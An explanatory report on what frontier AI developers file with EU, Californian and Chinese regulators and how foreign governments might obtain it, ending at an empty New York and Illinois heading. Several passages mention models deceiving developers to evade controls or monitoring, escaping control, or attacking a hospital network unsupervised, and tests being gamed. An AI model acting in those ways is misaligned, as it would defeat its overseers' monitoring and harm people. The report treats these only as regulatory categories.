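# Confidential and Public AI Safety Disclosures: What Reaches Foreign Governments

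## What is filed in confidence, what is published, and why do foreign governments care?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, know a good deal about the dangers of their models that outsiders don't. The European Union and California require them to report some of this to a public authority. China has required filings from providers of influential recommendation algorithms since 2022, and from public-facing generative AI services since 2023. The authorities keep much of what they receive confidential. A foreign government can read whatever developers and regulators publish. To learn more, it needs an agreement with the regulator, careful observation of what companies and officials visibly do, or an inside source.

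### What a developer knows that outsiders do not

Much of the private knowledge comes from testing. Before releasing a model, a developer checks whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and how easily a determined user can get round its safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook developers can sign to show they comply with the EU AI Act, indicates how detailed the results are. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory's report on one of the most capable models must cover the test procedures, the scoring methods, the techniques for drawing out the model's full abilities and comparisons with human performance. It must also include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The published version needs only a high-level summary of the results.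 The samples give a reader some basis for judging how hard the testers tried, which the summary alone does not.

Developers also know what has gone wrong. An incident report under the Code includes the chain of causes, the inputs, the model's outputs, the safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and any pattern of near misses. Signatories also record which kinds of attacker their security defences are meant to stop. Companies have reason not to publish this, since it would also show which attackers they do not expect to stop.

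Unreleased models are probably the largest blind spot. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report, often called a system card, when it deploys a new frontier model. The Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access mainly for development or testing. A company can therefore use a model heavily among its own staff without publishing a transparency report on it. The largest developers must still publish a safety framework that explains in general terms how they manage severe risks, including the risk that a model used internally evades human oversight. They send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state in confidence.

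Under the Code, signatories should give Europe's regulator a high-level account of the techniques and resources they plan to use over the next six months, and of how they expect future models to differ. California's law does not require this. For a rival government, this account may well be the most interesting part of the file.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry. They listed safety and security practices, testing before release, the acquisition of training data and the effects of models in use. Publication was largely voluntary at the time, and California's Act has since increased disclosure in the first two areas.

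### Public disclosure and regulator-held disclosure

Public disclosure is information that a developer or an authority publishes. Regulator-held disclosure is information that a developer gives to a public authority, which must keep it confidential. Gauci explains why lawyers distinguish between the two in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, an article on the University of Oxford's law faculty blog. Publication exposes a company to copying and reverse engineering, while confidential disclosure lets officials examine the same material and leaves the trade secret intact.

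Gauci, a Maltese lawyer, also argues that the EU AI Act fails to make this distinction. That seems too strong, because a single paragraph of Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and, separately, to publish a summary of the content they used for training (European Commission, *Article 53* page, text as of 27 July 2026). His narrower complaint, that the Act has no detailed procedure for settling disputes over what is confidential, is more persuasive.

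A regulator may not hold every document it is entitled to see, because developers must file some information and produce the rest only on request. A standing duty to file requires the developer to send information whenever a certain event or date arrives, while a document subject to a duty to produce stays with the company until the authority demands it. EU law uses both. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable models, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules. They have to provide technical documentation only on request. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, the information it wants, a deadline and the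 fines for misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to request information as the foundation of the enforcement system, since the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about the models.

If the Commission has never asked for a document, it does not have it, so a foreign government cannot get it through an exchange agreement with Brussels or by breaking into the AI Office. However, signatories to the Code of Practice send their full safety framework and model reports to the AI Office without being asked, so foreign governments could obtain those documents in either way.

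California imposes standing reporting duties. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send Cal OES summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers can file both kinds of document in confidence and members of the public can also report incidents.

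China's arrangements are harder to describe because officials have written down less of the procedure. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructs the procedure from policy documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. Companies first complete a fairly easy algorithm registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Generative AI products open to the public then need a tougher filing, for which the company submits its internal safety assessment and test questions and opens accounts so officials can try the model before launch. Several rounds of adjustment and retesting may follow. The government publishes only the successful filings.

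| | What developers file | With whom | What anyone can read | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Serious incident reports; full safety frameworks and model reports from Code signatories; technical documentation on request | AI Office | Summary of training content; summaries of frameworks and model reports where needed to manage risk | European Commission; artificialintelligenceact.eu |
| **California** | Critical safety incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | OES | Safety frameworks; transparency reports on deployed models | California Legislature |
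| **China** | Algorithm details and self-assessment; for public generative AI, also test questions, blocked keywords and test accounts | CAC, central and provincial | Lists of successful filings; short registry entries | Bit Wise |

China has published many filings, but they contain little detail. When the CAC released its first thirty algorithm filings in August 2022, the public entries usually ran to a single page, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022). By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) recorded another 72 in a CAC notice of 13 May 2026. Many of these services have little to do with frontier AI.

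The confidential files also cover different subjects, so a foreign government could not simply compare them. European and Californian filings concern severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected Chinese officials to focus on whether a model's output is politically and socially acceptable. A complete Chinese file might therefore cover censorship in detail but contain little about biological weapons.

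Regulators also don't learn everything the developer knows. California's Act counts the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service that copied a model might therefore never trigger a report to the state. The EU's Code does cover such thefts, and an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days.

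### Why a foreign state wants the information

The most immediate reason is self-defence. A model that can find flaws in widely used software threatens every government that runs the software, wherever the developer is based. Early notice of the capability gives officials time to repair their systems. A report on an actual attack is even more useful, because it shows how the attacker got past the safeguards. These warnings need to arrive quickly. The Code gives developers two days to notify the AI Office when an incident disrupts critical infrastructure, and a warning that reached another government some months later would help little.

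Governments also want to judge whether a rival country is developing AI carefully, because if a developer loses control of a model, the damage could spread abroad. They want to know whether the developer tests for this danger, whether it has ever held back a model as a result, and whether its own government would notice if it skipped precautions. General descriptions of policy help answer these questions, but evidence that a company followed its policy when doing so was inconvenient would help more.

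Safety information is hardest to use when a state is deciding whether it can safely restrain its own AI development. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, Barnett (2026) argues that a state which slows its AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals, so restraint can last only if each side can verify what the other is doing. On this account, honesty is not enough, because a state that has faithfully counted its AI chips must still convince a rival that no more are running in a military data centre, and a state that has deleted a dangerous model may be unable to prove that no copies remain.

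Barnett proposes heavy monitoring because he wants governments to keep the option of halting frontier development. He concedes that such monitoring would be less useful to governments willing to accept much less assurance, such as through rules based on reports from companies' own safety frameworks. The EU and California have roughly this kind of rule. If Barnett is right, a rival could read every filing in Brussels and Sacramento and still lack sufficient grounds for holding back its own development. Someone who thinks a modest slowdown would do little strategic harm could reasonably settle for weaker evidence.

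States can ease this kind of suspicion through confidence-building measures, which are steps one state takes to reduce another's fear of its intentions or activities. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, thirty-five states from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral Europe agreed to give each other 21 days' notice of major military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The notice made a neighbour less likely to mistake an exercise for the start of an invasion, even though it did not reduce any state's forces. In 1986 the same states added on-site inspections that a host could not refuse, so they no longer had to take the notices on trust.

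### Four routes across a border

Safety information can reach a foreign government through publication, official exchange, inference from visible actions, or leak or theft. Each route can be judged by whether the information arrives and whether the recipient can believe it. The Helsinki notices delivered the information, and the inspections of 1986 did much to make it believable.

Published disclosures reach foreign governments most easily, because even a hostile ministry can download a safety framework. The ministry has some reason to believe what it reads, since California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But only the state's attorney general can sue, and developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.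 They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, so a foreign reader may learn roughly what kind of information is missing, but seldom more. The central difficulty in using disclosure to reassure a rival is that the omitted details are often the ones that would make the rest convincing.

Governments can also share the confidential material itself through official exchanges. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, the Commission and EU member states may share confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The recipient would see what a developer told its regulator under threat of fines, and could ask follow-up questions. It would still have to trust the regulator not to have left anything out. The larger obstacle is getting an arrangement at all,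 and the governments most worried about a rival's AI are presumably the least likely to have one with that rival.

Officials can draw inferences without anyone's permission by watching for a postponed release, a sudden change in a product or a service that never appears on a public list. Companies are reluctant to delay a valuable product for show, so such actions are fairly credible signs that something happened, but it is harder to work out what. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated that only about 45% of China's 305 models had completed registration. That figure does not establish that the CAC had found fault with the others. Bit Wise pointed out that academic institutes had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to put them online, and that a company that does not pass simply adjusts its model and tries again.

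A leak or theft can give a foreign government what the other routes leave out, including the samples, the security measures and the plans for the next model. Success depends on luck or on the skill of an intelligence service, and regulators try to make it difficult. OES, for example, must restrict its internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. A stolen filing has one advantage as evidence, because its author did not write it to impress the government that stole it. But it may be incomplete, out of date or planted, and that government can hardly ask the developer to verify it.

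## What does the EU AI Office receive, and what may it pass to third countries?

The AI Office may share a developer's confidential files with a regulator in a third country (in EU law, any state outside the European Union) only under an arrangement that guarantees confidentiality. No existing arrangement appears to clearly meet this legal test. A foreign government that asks the Office for a confidential safety file today should therefore expect a refusal, even if it is friendly and has a good reason to ask.

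The files could be valuable partly because they may cover companies from rival countries. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, the rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that places one on the EU market, wherever it is based. An American developer and a Chinese developer that both offer models in Europe must give the AI Office the same documents, so the Office may hold files on both.

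### What developers must write down

Under Article 53, developers must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must contain at least the items in Annex XI, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act marked up with the July 2026 amendments. The developer must record the model's architecture and number of parameters, how it trained the model and why it made its main design choices, the source and amount of the training data, and the computing power, time and energy used for training.

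For a model with systemic risk, the documentation must also describe the developer's evaluations in detail and give the results. Where applicable, it must describe adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and any later training meant to change the model's behaviour. A competitor could learn a good deal from this documentation about how to build a similar model, but would not get the model itself, because Annex XI does not require developers to include the weights or source code.

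Article 53 exempts some developers from keeping this documentation. According to the European Commission text, the exemption covers models released under a free and open-source licence, with their weights and architecture public, unless they pose systemic risk. This matters for China, whose developers release many of the strongest downloadable models. The AI Office might have no technical documentation to request for a less powerful Chinese model of this kind, though the developer would still have to publish a summary of the training content.

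Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, assess and reduce the risks they pose at EU level, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The records from most of this work stay with the company. The exception is serious incidents, which developers must report.

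### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), and information requests followed that month. Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission progressively stronger powers.

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any further information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act. Because of this stated purpose, the AI Office could not properly demand a document it did not hold just to send it to a foreign regulator.

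Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a model itself when the developer's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The results would probably be better evidence for a foreign government than a developer's own report, because the developer would not have chosen the test.

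If the AI Office finds a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to comply with its obligations, add safeguards, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can also make the developer's own promises legally binding. Outsiders may not hear about these actions. The July amendments require the AI Office to publish its non-compliance decisions about the AI systems it supervises, including the company's name and any penalty, but the articles on general-purpose models do not require this.

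Developers who intentionally or negligently give the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. Lawfare gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failing to comply with information requests, which appears to be a mistake. Those figures are in Article 99, which concerns misleading answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI products. The amendments also apply them to the AI Office when it supervises AI *systems*, meaning products built on models. Article 101 covers the models and has no lower tier. Lawfare put 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the two maximums differ by at least €6 billion in its case.

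These are maximum amounts, and the Commission must set any fine in proportion to the offence.

### What signatories send without being asked

Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to send much of this material routinely. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part of the Code that covers models with systemic risk. Signatories give the AI Office their full, unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The framework defines risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and describes the protections the company would need at each tier. It also estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. That estimate would clearly be useful to a foreign government, because it is the developer's own forecast of how soon its models will become more dangerous.

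The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. In the report, the signatory must justify its view that the model's risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also explain how it decided to proceed, including whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision. Developers of the most capable models update their reports at least every six months, with some exceptions.

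Parts of the report would help a competitor build better models. Signatories must tell the AI Office about developments that materially change the overall risk, and the Code's examples include new ways of improving capabilities, more efficient architectures and techniques that make it easier to spread training across many sites. Sharing a complete report might therefore help the recipient build more capable models, which seems a good reason for the AI Office to share only extracts, if it shares anything.

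Signatories must also omit from the report anything their own countries' national security laws require them to withhold, and the AI Office cannot obtain what they leave out. The US government could in principle use such a law to keep an American company's most sensitive findings from the AI Office, and the Chinese government could do the same with a Chinese signatory. A third country that obtained the AI Office's copy would get the redacted version.

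Signatories report serious incidents in stages. The first report is due within a period that depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the loss of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

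The period begins when the company learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The initial report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The root cause analysis, which explains how safeguards failed, can come later. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and its final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. So the AI Office may wait months for the details that would most help another government prevent a similar attack.

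The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's rules on data breaches, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. If companies doubt it, they may describe incidents less frankly.

The public gets much less than the AI Office. Signatories can leave sensitive material out of the summaries they publish, and the Code's commitment on serious incidents does not require them to publish anything.

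### Who has signed

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories. The best known are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, and the European companies Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The other 13 are Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting duties described above.

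That chapter will not apply to everyone on the list. Its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

No major Chinese developer has signed the code. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the non-signatories, along with Meta. These companies must still obey the Act if they place models on the EU market, and Lawfare notes that the Commission tells non-signatories in its guidelines to expect more information requests. Until it makes such a request, the Commission may have little information about a Chinese developer beyond any incident reports and the required notice that a model has reached the systemic-risk category.

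The AI Office's files therefore probably contain much more about American companies than about Chinese ones. The Chinese government would have more to gain from seeing them than the US government would.

### How the Commission inspects models and settles disputes over secrecy

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how the European Commission evaluates models and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission may request access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that runs the model, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It may also request every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

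The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logs that could record what the evaluators do, probably because a developer who saw the tests could train the model to pass them. But the logs would also help the developer investigate any misuse of the evaluators' access. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies in Brussels, argued in April that switching them off would conflict with the developer's duty under Article 55 to keep its model secure. It suggested a controlled testing environment that kept the logs running. The final regulation keeps the power but limits it to what is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

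The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. To judge their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with an AI company, and any contracts they have had with one over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation's independence test has no separate check for ties to foreign governments. The experts must keep what they learn confidential and protect it with appropriate security.

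CCIA Europe's main procedural complaint was about access to the Commission's file. A developer facing a possible fine needs to see the evidence against it, but some of that evidence may come from other companies. Under the final text, the developer gets a redacted copy of every document the preliminary findings mention. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the developer hires and names to the Commission in advance, may normally read the whole unredacted file except the authorities' internal papers and correspondence. They may not show it to the developer or use it for anything else. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

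CCIA Europe thought that the draft allowed far too many people to see unredacted documents and gave the Commission too much discretion over redactions. The final text did not abandon the approach, though it moved towards the industry on some smaller points:

| Subject | CCIA Europe's position on the draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the unredacted file | Limit it to people with a need to know, and strengthen the safeguards | Named outside advisers may read it under binding terms |
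| Time to object before disclosure | Longer than one week | One week |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least four weeks, instead of 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Choice of outside experts | A formal right to object | Developers may submit reasoned observations |
| Method of sharing live data | Consult the developer | The Commission may invite the developer to propose other methods |

The industry's concern about file access seems reasonable, since each additional reader could leak a document. But a developer could hardly defend itself against evidence that nobody on its side had read. Restricting access to named outsiders is a sensible compromise, provided they keep to the terms.

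The regulation also sets out how the Commission decides whether information is confidential. The Commission may require a company to mark the passages it considers confidential, justify each claim and supply a redacted version with a short description of what was removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it must warn the company, which has a week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing anything.

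This supplies much of the procedure that Gauci found missing from the AI Act, but it covers only documents that the Commission obtains for formal proceedings, not the model reports that signatories send routinely.

### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 is the Act's general confidentiality rule. Artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the date it came into force, but the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the confidentiality rules among those that applied before then. The Code, published in July 2025, also includes a promise that the AI Office will treat signatories' information under Article 78.

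The first paragraph requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information. The trade secrets rule has an exception based on the EU's trade secrets directive, which protects people who expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Separate EU rules govern public access to documents.

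The second paragraph allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. They must protect it against cyberattack and delete it once they no longer need it. If a foreign regulator waits several years to ask for a file, the AI Office may have already deleted it.

Paragraph three of Article 78 mainly protects information about high-risk AI systems used by police, border and immigration authorities, and has little to do with frontier models. In some cases it requires officials to consult the authority that supplied the information before disclosing it. Nothing in Article 78 gives an AI developer a veto over what the Commission shares abroad.

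Article 78's fourth paragraph preserves any existing rights and duties of the authorities to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. This may help foreign governments a little. If the AI Office learned that a model could exploit a flaw in widely used software, it could arguably warn other countries about the flaw without handing over the developer's report. But the paragraph creates no new right to share files, and "cross-border" may refer mainly to cooperation within the EU. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page, which gives the reasoning behind Article 78, mentions cooperation between EU and national authorities but does not mention foreign authorities.

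### When the Commission may share files abroad

Paragraph 5 is the only part of Article 78 that expressly covers sharing confidential information with third countries. It allows the Commission and member states to share such information under several conditions, but does not require them to.

Article 78 requires the exchange to be necessary but does not specify for what purpose, so the Commission has some freedom to decide. A regulator investigating an incident that involved the same model in both jurisdictions would have a strong case. If a ministry wanted to know how far ahead American companies were, its case would be weak and the Commission would have good reason to suspect its motives.

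The exchange must also be consistent with international and trade agreements. This probably affects what the Commission can send more than which countries it can send it to. World Trade Organization rules, for example, require all members, including the EU, China and the United States, to protect trade secrets. A transfer could breach these rules if it exposed a company's source code to competitors, but probably not if the information were properly protected.

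The recipient must be a regulatory authority, which could exclude some of the bodies best able to understand the files. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter praised the technical staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but noted that the institute has no regulation to enforce. On a strict reading, it does not qualify. China's CAC would easily meet this condition.

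The Commission could perhaps read the term more broadly. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, has a similar clause, but it refers to "relevant authorities", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The difference suggests that the AI Act's wording is narrower, although it could be an accident of drafting.

The last condition is what currently stops exchanges. The Commission or member states must have concluded a confidentiality arrangement with the third country, and it must guarantee an adequate level of confidentiality. The arrangement may be bilateral or multilateral, so a group of regulators could share a single agreement. Article 78 does not define "adequate" or set up a procedure for deciding what qualifies.

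No published arrangement clearly satisfies this condition. The AI Office has an arrangement with Singapore, but a general agreement to cooperate on AI safety would not be enough unless it also guaranteed confidentiality. An unpublished arrangement could exist, because Article 78 does not require publication.

The EU could fairly easily conclude such an arrangement with a close partner whose regulators already handle commercial secrets. An arrangement with China is much harder to imagine, since the Commission would have to be satisfied that the CAC would not share files on American models with anyone else. For an arrangement with the United States, the Commission would first have to identify a federal body that counted as a regulator of frontier AI.

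The safety chapter's drafters wanted the AI Office to do more internationally. They expected it to gain "unique insights" from developers' reports, and urged it to work closely with other jurisdictions while protecting trade secrets and taking account of security risks. The Office can do some of this without an arrangement. For example, its officials could advise foreign counterparts on which kinds of tests are most informative, as long as they don't reveal what a particular company has filed.

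### What would happen to a request for a model report

Suppose a country outside the EU has its own AI law and a regulator to enforce it. The regulator worries that an American company's new model could help people make biological weapons, and it asks the AI Office for the model report.

The AI Office would first check whether it had the report, which it almost certainly would if the company had signed the Code. If the regulator had asked about a DeepSeek model instead, there might be no report, and the AI Office could demand documents from DeepSeek only for the Office's own work under the Act.

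The AI Office would then separate the public material from the confidential. It could send the published summary to anyone. The rest of the report would fall under Article 78, so the Office would look for a confidentiality arrangement with the regulator's country. Finding none, it would have to refuse.

The regulator could still ask the company directly. Article 78 restricts people who obtain information while applying the Act, and does not prevent a developer from sharing its own report. The company might agree if it wanted to sell the model in that country, although American law could limit what it could send.

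If the EU and the regulator's country later concluded a suitable arrangement, the AI Office could reconsider. It would have to decide how much of the report the regulator needed and check that the transfer complied with any relevant trade agreements. The biological test results, methods and sample outputs would be clearly relevant to the regulator's concern, but the AI Office could reasonably leave out the company's security measures and its plans for the next six months.

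Even then, the AI Office could refuse a foreign regulator's request or take as long as it liked to answer, because Article 78 sets no deadline. By contrast, if a national authority within the EU cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for help, and the AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

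It also does not require the AI Office to tell the American company about the transfer. The week's notice under the implementing regulation would not apply to an ordinary model report. It is unclear whether it would apply to documents in an enforcement file, because sending them to another regulator in confidence might not count as disclosure. To find out which governments might read its report, a company would have to check the EU's confidentiality arrangements, if the EU published them.

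## What do US developers file with state and federal authorities, and who may see it?

American developers send their mandatory safety filings to the states and deal with the federal government mostly voluntarily. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws lists foreign governments among the authorities that may receive a developer's filings, although New York's wording leaves some doubt.

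### Who must file in California

The California Legislature defined a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a company can cross the threshold by further training an existing model. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that figure, which means the AI Office oversees some models that fall outside California's law.

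The definition does not mention nationality or location. A Chinese developer that used enough computing power would seem to meet it, though California would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets.

The heaviest duties apply only to developers above California's $500 million revenue threshold. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could train one of the world's most capable models, and California would require only incident reports and a basic transparency report from it. The laboratory would not have to publish a safety framework or tell OES about the risks of using the model internally.

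### What counts as a critical safety incident

Developers must report four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

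SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, and the definition excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities.

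Only the deception category covers events that have not yet harmed anyone, so it is the most likely to give another government early warning. But it applies only if the developer itself judges that the risk has materially increased. The definitions are so narrow that it is unclear whether a developer had to report an incident like the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Developers have 24 hours to report an imminent threat to life, but they may report it to the police or another suitable authority instead of OES. Since the ordinary deadline is 15 days, OES could hear about an emergency two weeks after a local police force did.

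The reports can also be very short. OES's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may add to the report later but does not have to, whereas signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must eventually explain what caused an incident. A foreign government that somehow obtained an incident report from OES might learn that a model had deceived its developer, but not how.

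The summaries of risk from internal use are harder to judge, because SB 53 does not list what they must contain. A large developer summarises whatever assessments it has made, so one company might send several pages of test results and another a few paragraphs of general assurances.

### What California developers publish

Large developers must cover ten subjects in their public safety frameworks. These include the thresholds at which they consider a model's capabilities dangerous, their use of outside evaluators, their response to incidents and the security of unreleased weights. They must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and justify the change. A foreign ministry could learn from these revisions, particularly if a company relaxed a commitment shortly before releasing a model.

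Every frontier developer's transparency report must give basic facts about the model, such as its release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

California's confidential filings cover incidents and internal use, which are different subjects from those in the published documents. In the EU, the confidential filings are fuller versions of what developers publish. California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) does not automatically receive the detailed test results behind a transparency report.

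OES also does not automatically receive the passages that developers redact. Developers may redact text to protect secrets or security, or to comply with another law. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, but SB 53 does not require them to send OES a copy. A foreign government with full access to OES's files might therefore still see the same redactions as the public.

### Who may read the California filings

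The California Public Records Act gives people a right to request documents from public bodies. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and reports from employees who raise safety concerns from that law. The Legislature's stated reason was that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

OES and the state's attorney general may send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Although SB 53 does not say so outright, OES is probably not allowed to send the reports to foreign governments, because they are not on the list and courts often read a list of permitted recipients as complete.

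The list does not cover summaries of internal-use assessments, and SB 53 does not expressly authorise OES to share them with anyone, including the federal government. Perhaps a federal official could qualify under the need-to-know rule, but the more natural reading is that the summaries stay at OES. If so, fewer people can read these summaries than any of the other filings, although a foreign government could learn the most about unreleased models from them.

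SB 53 also protects some employees who report directly to a federal authority. A company may not retaliate against an employee for such a report if the employee is responsible for managing catastrophic risks and reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from such a risk. This protection does not cover an employee who tells a foreign regulator.

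### What a federal agency could pass on

SB 53 sets no conditions on what a federal agency may do with an incident report, and California would have little ability to enforce any. Federal law sets the limits. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The Freedom of Information Act allows agencies to withhold confidential commercial information from people who request it. If an agency classified its own analysis of an incident, it would also have to follow the rules on releasing classified information to other governments.

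These rules protect the developer's secrets more than they protect the fact that an incident occurred. If OES told the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that a model had broken into a hospital network without human direction, CISA could probably warn its counterparts in allied countries about the method of attack and recommend a fix, without naming the developer or handing over its report. An ally might therefore act on information from a California filing without knowing that the filing existed. SB 53 does not require anyone to tell the developer that the information was shared.

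The federal government can also reduce what reaches OES. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract could conceivably stop a developer from reporting an incident to the state. OES may also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that chose this option might no longer need to report incidents to California.

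### The first annual report

From 1 January 2027, OES must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. No report was due by early December 2026, and the OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* lists none.

OES must leave out of its report anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It sends the report to the Legislature and the Governor. SB 53 does not expressly require OES to put the report online, but a report to the Legislature would probably become public before long. The attorney general must produce a similar report about employees' disclosures. Neither report has to cover the internal-use summaries.

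The report may not be very informative. So few companies are large enough to file that readers might guess which one had an incident, and OES may remove more detail to prevent this. If the report records no incidents, a foreign government will not know whether the year was safe or whether accidents occurred that fell outside the four definitions.

### New York and Illinois

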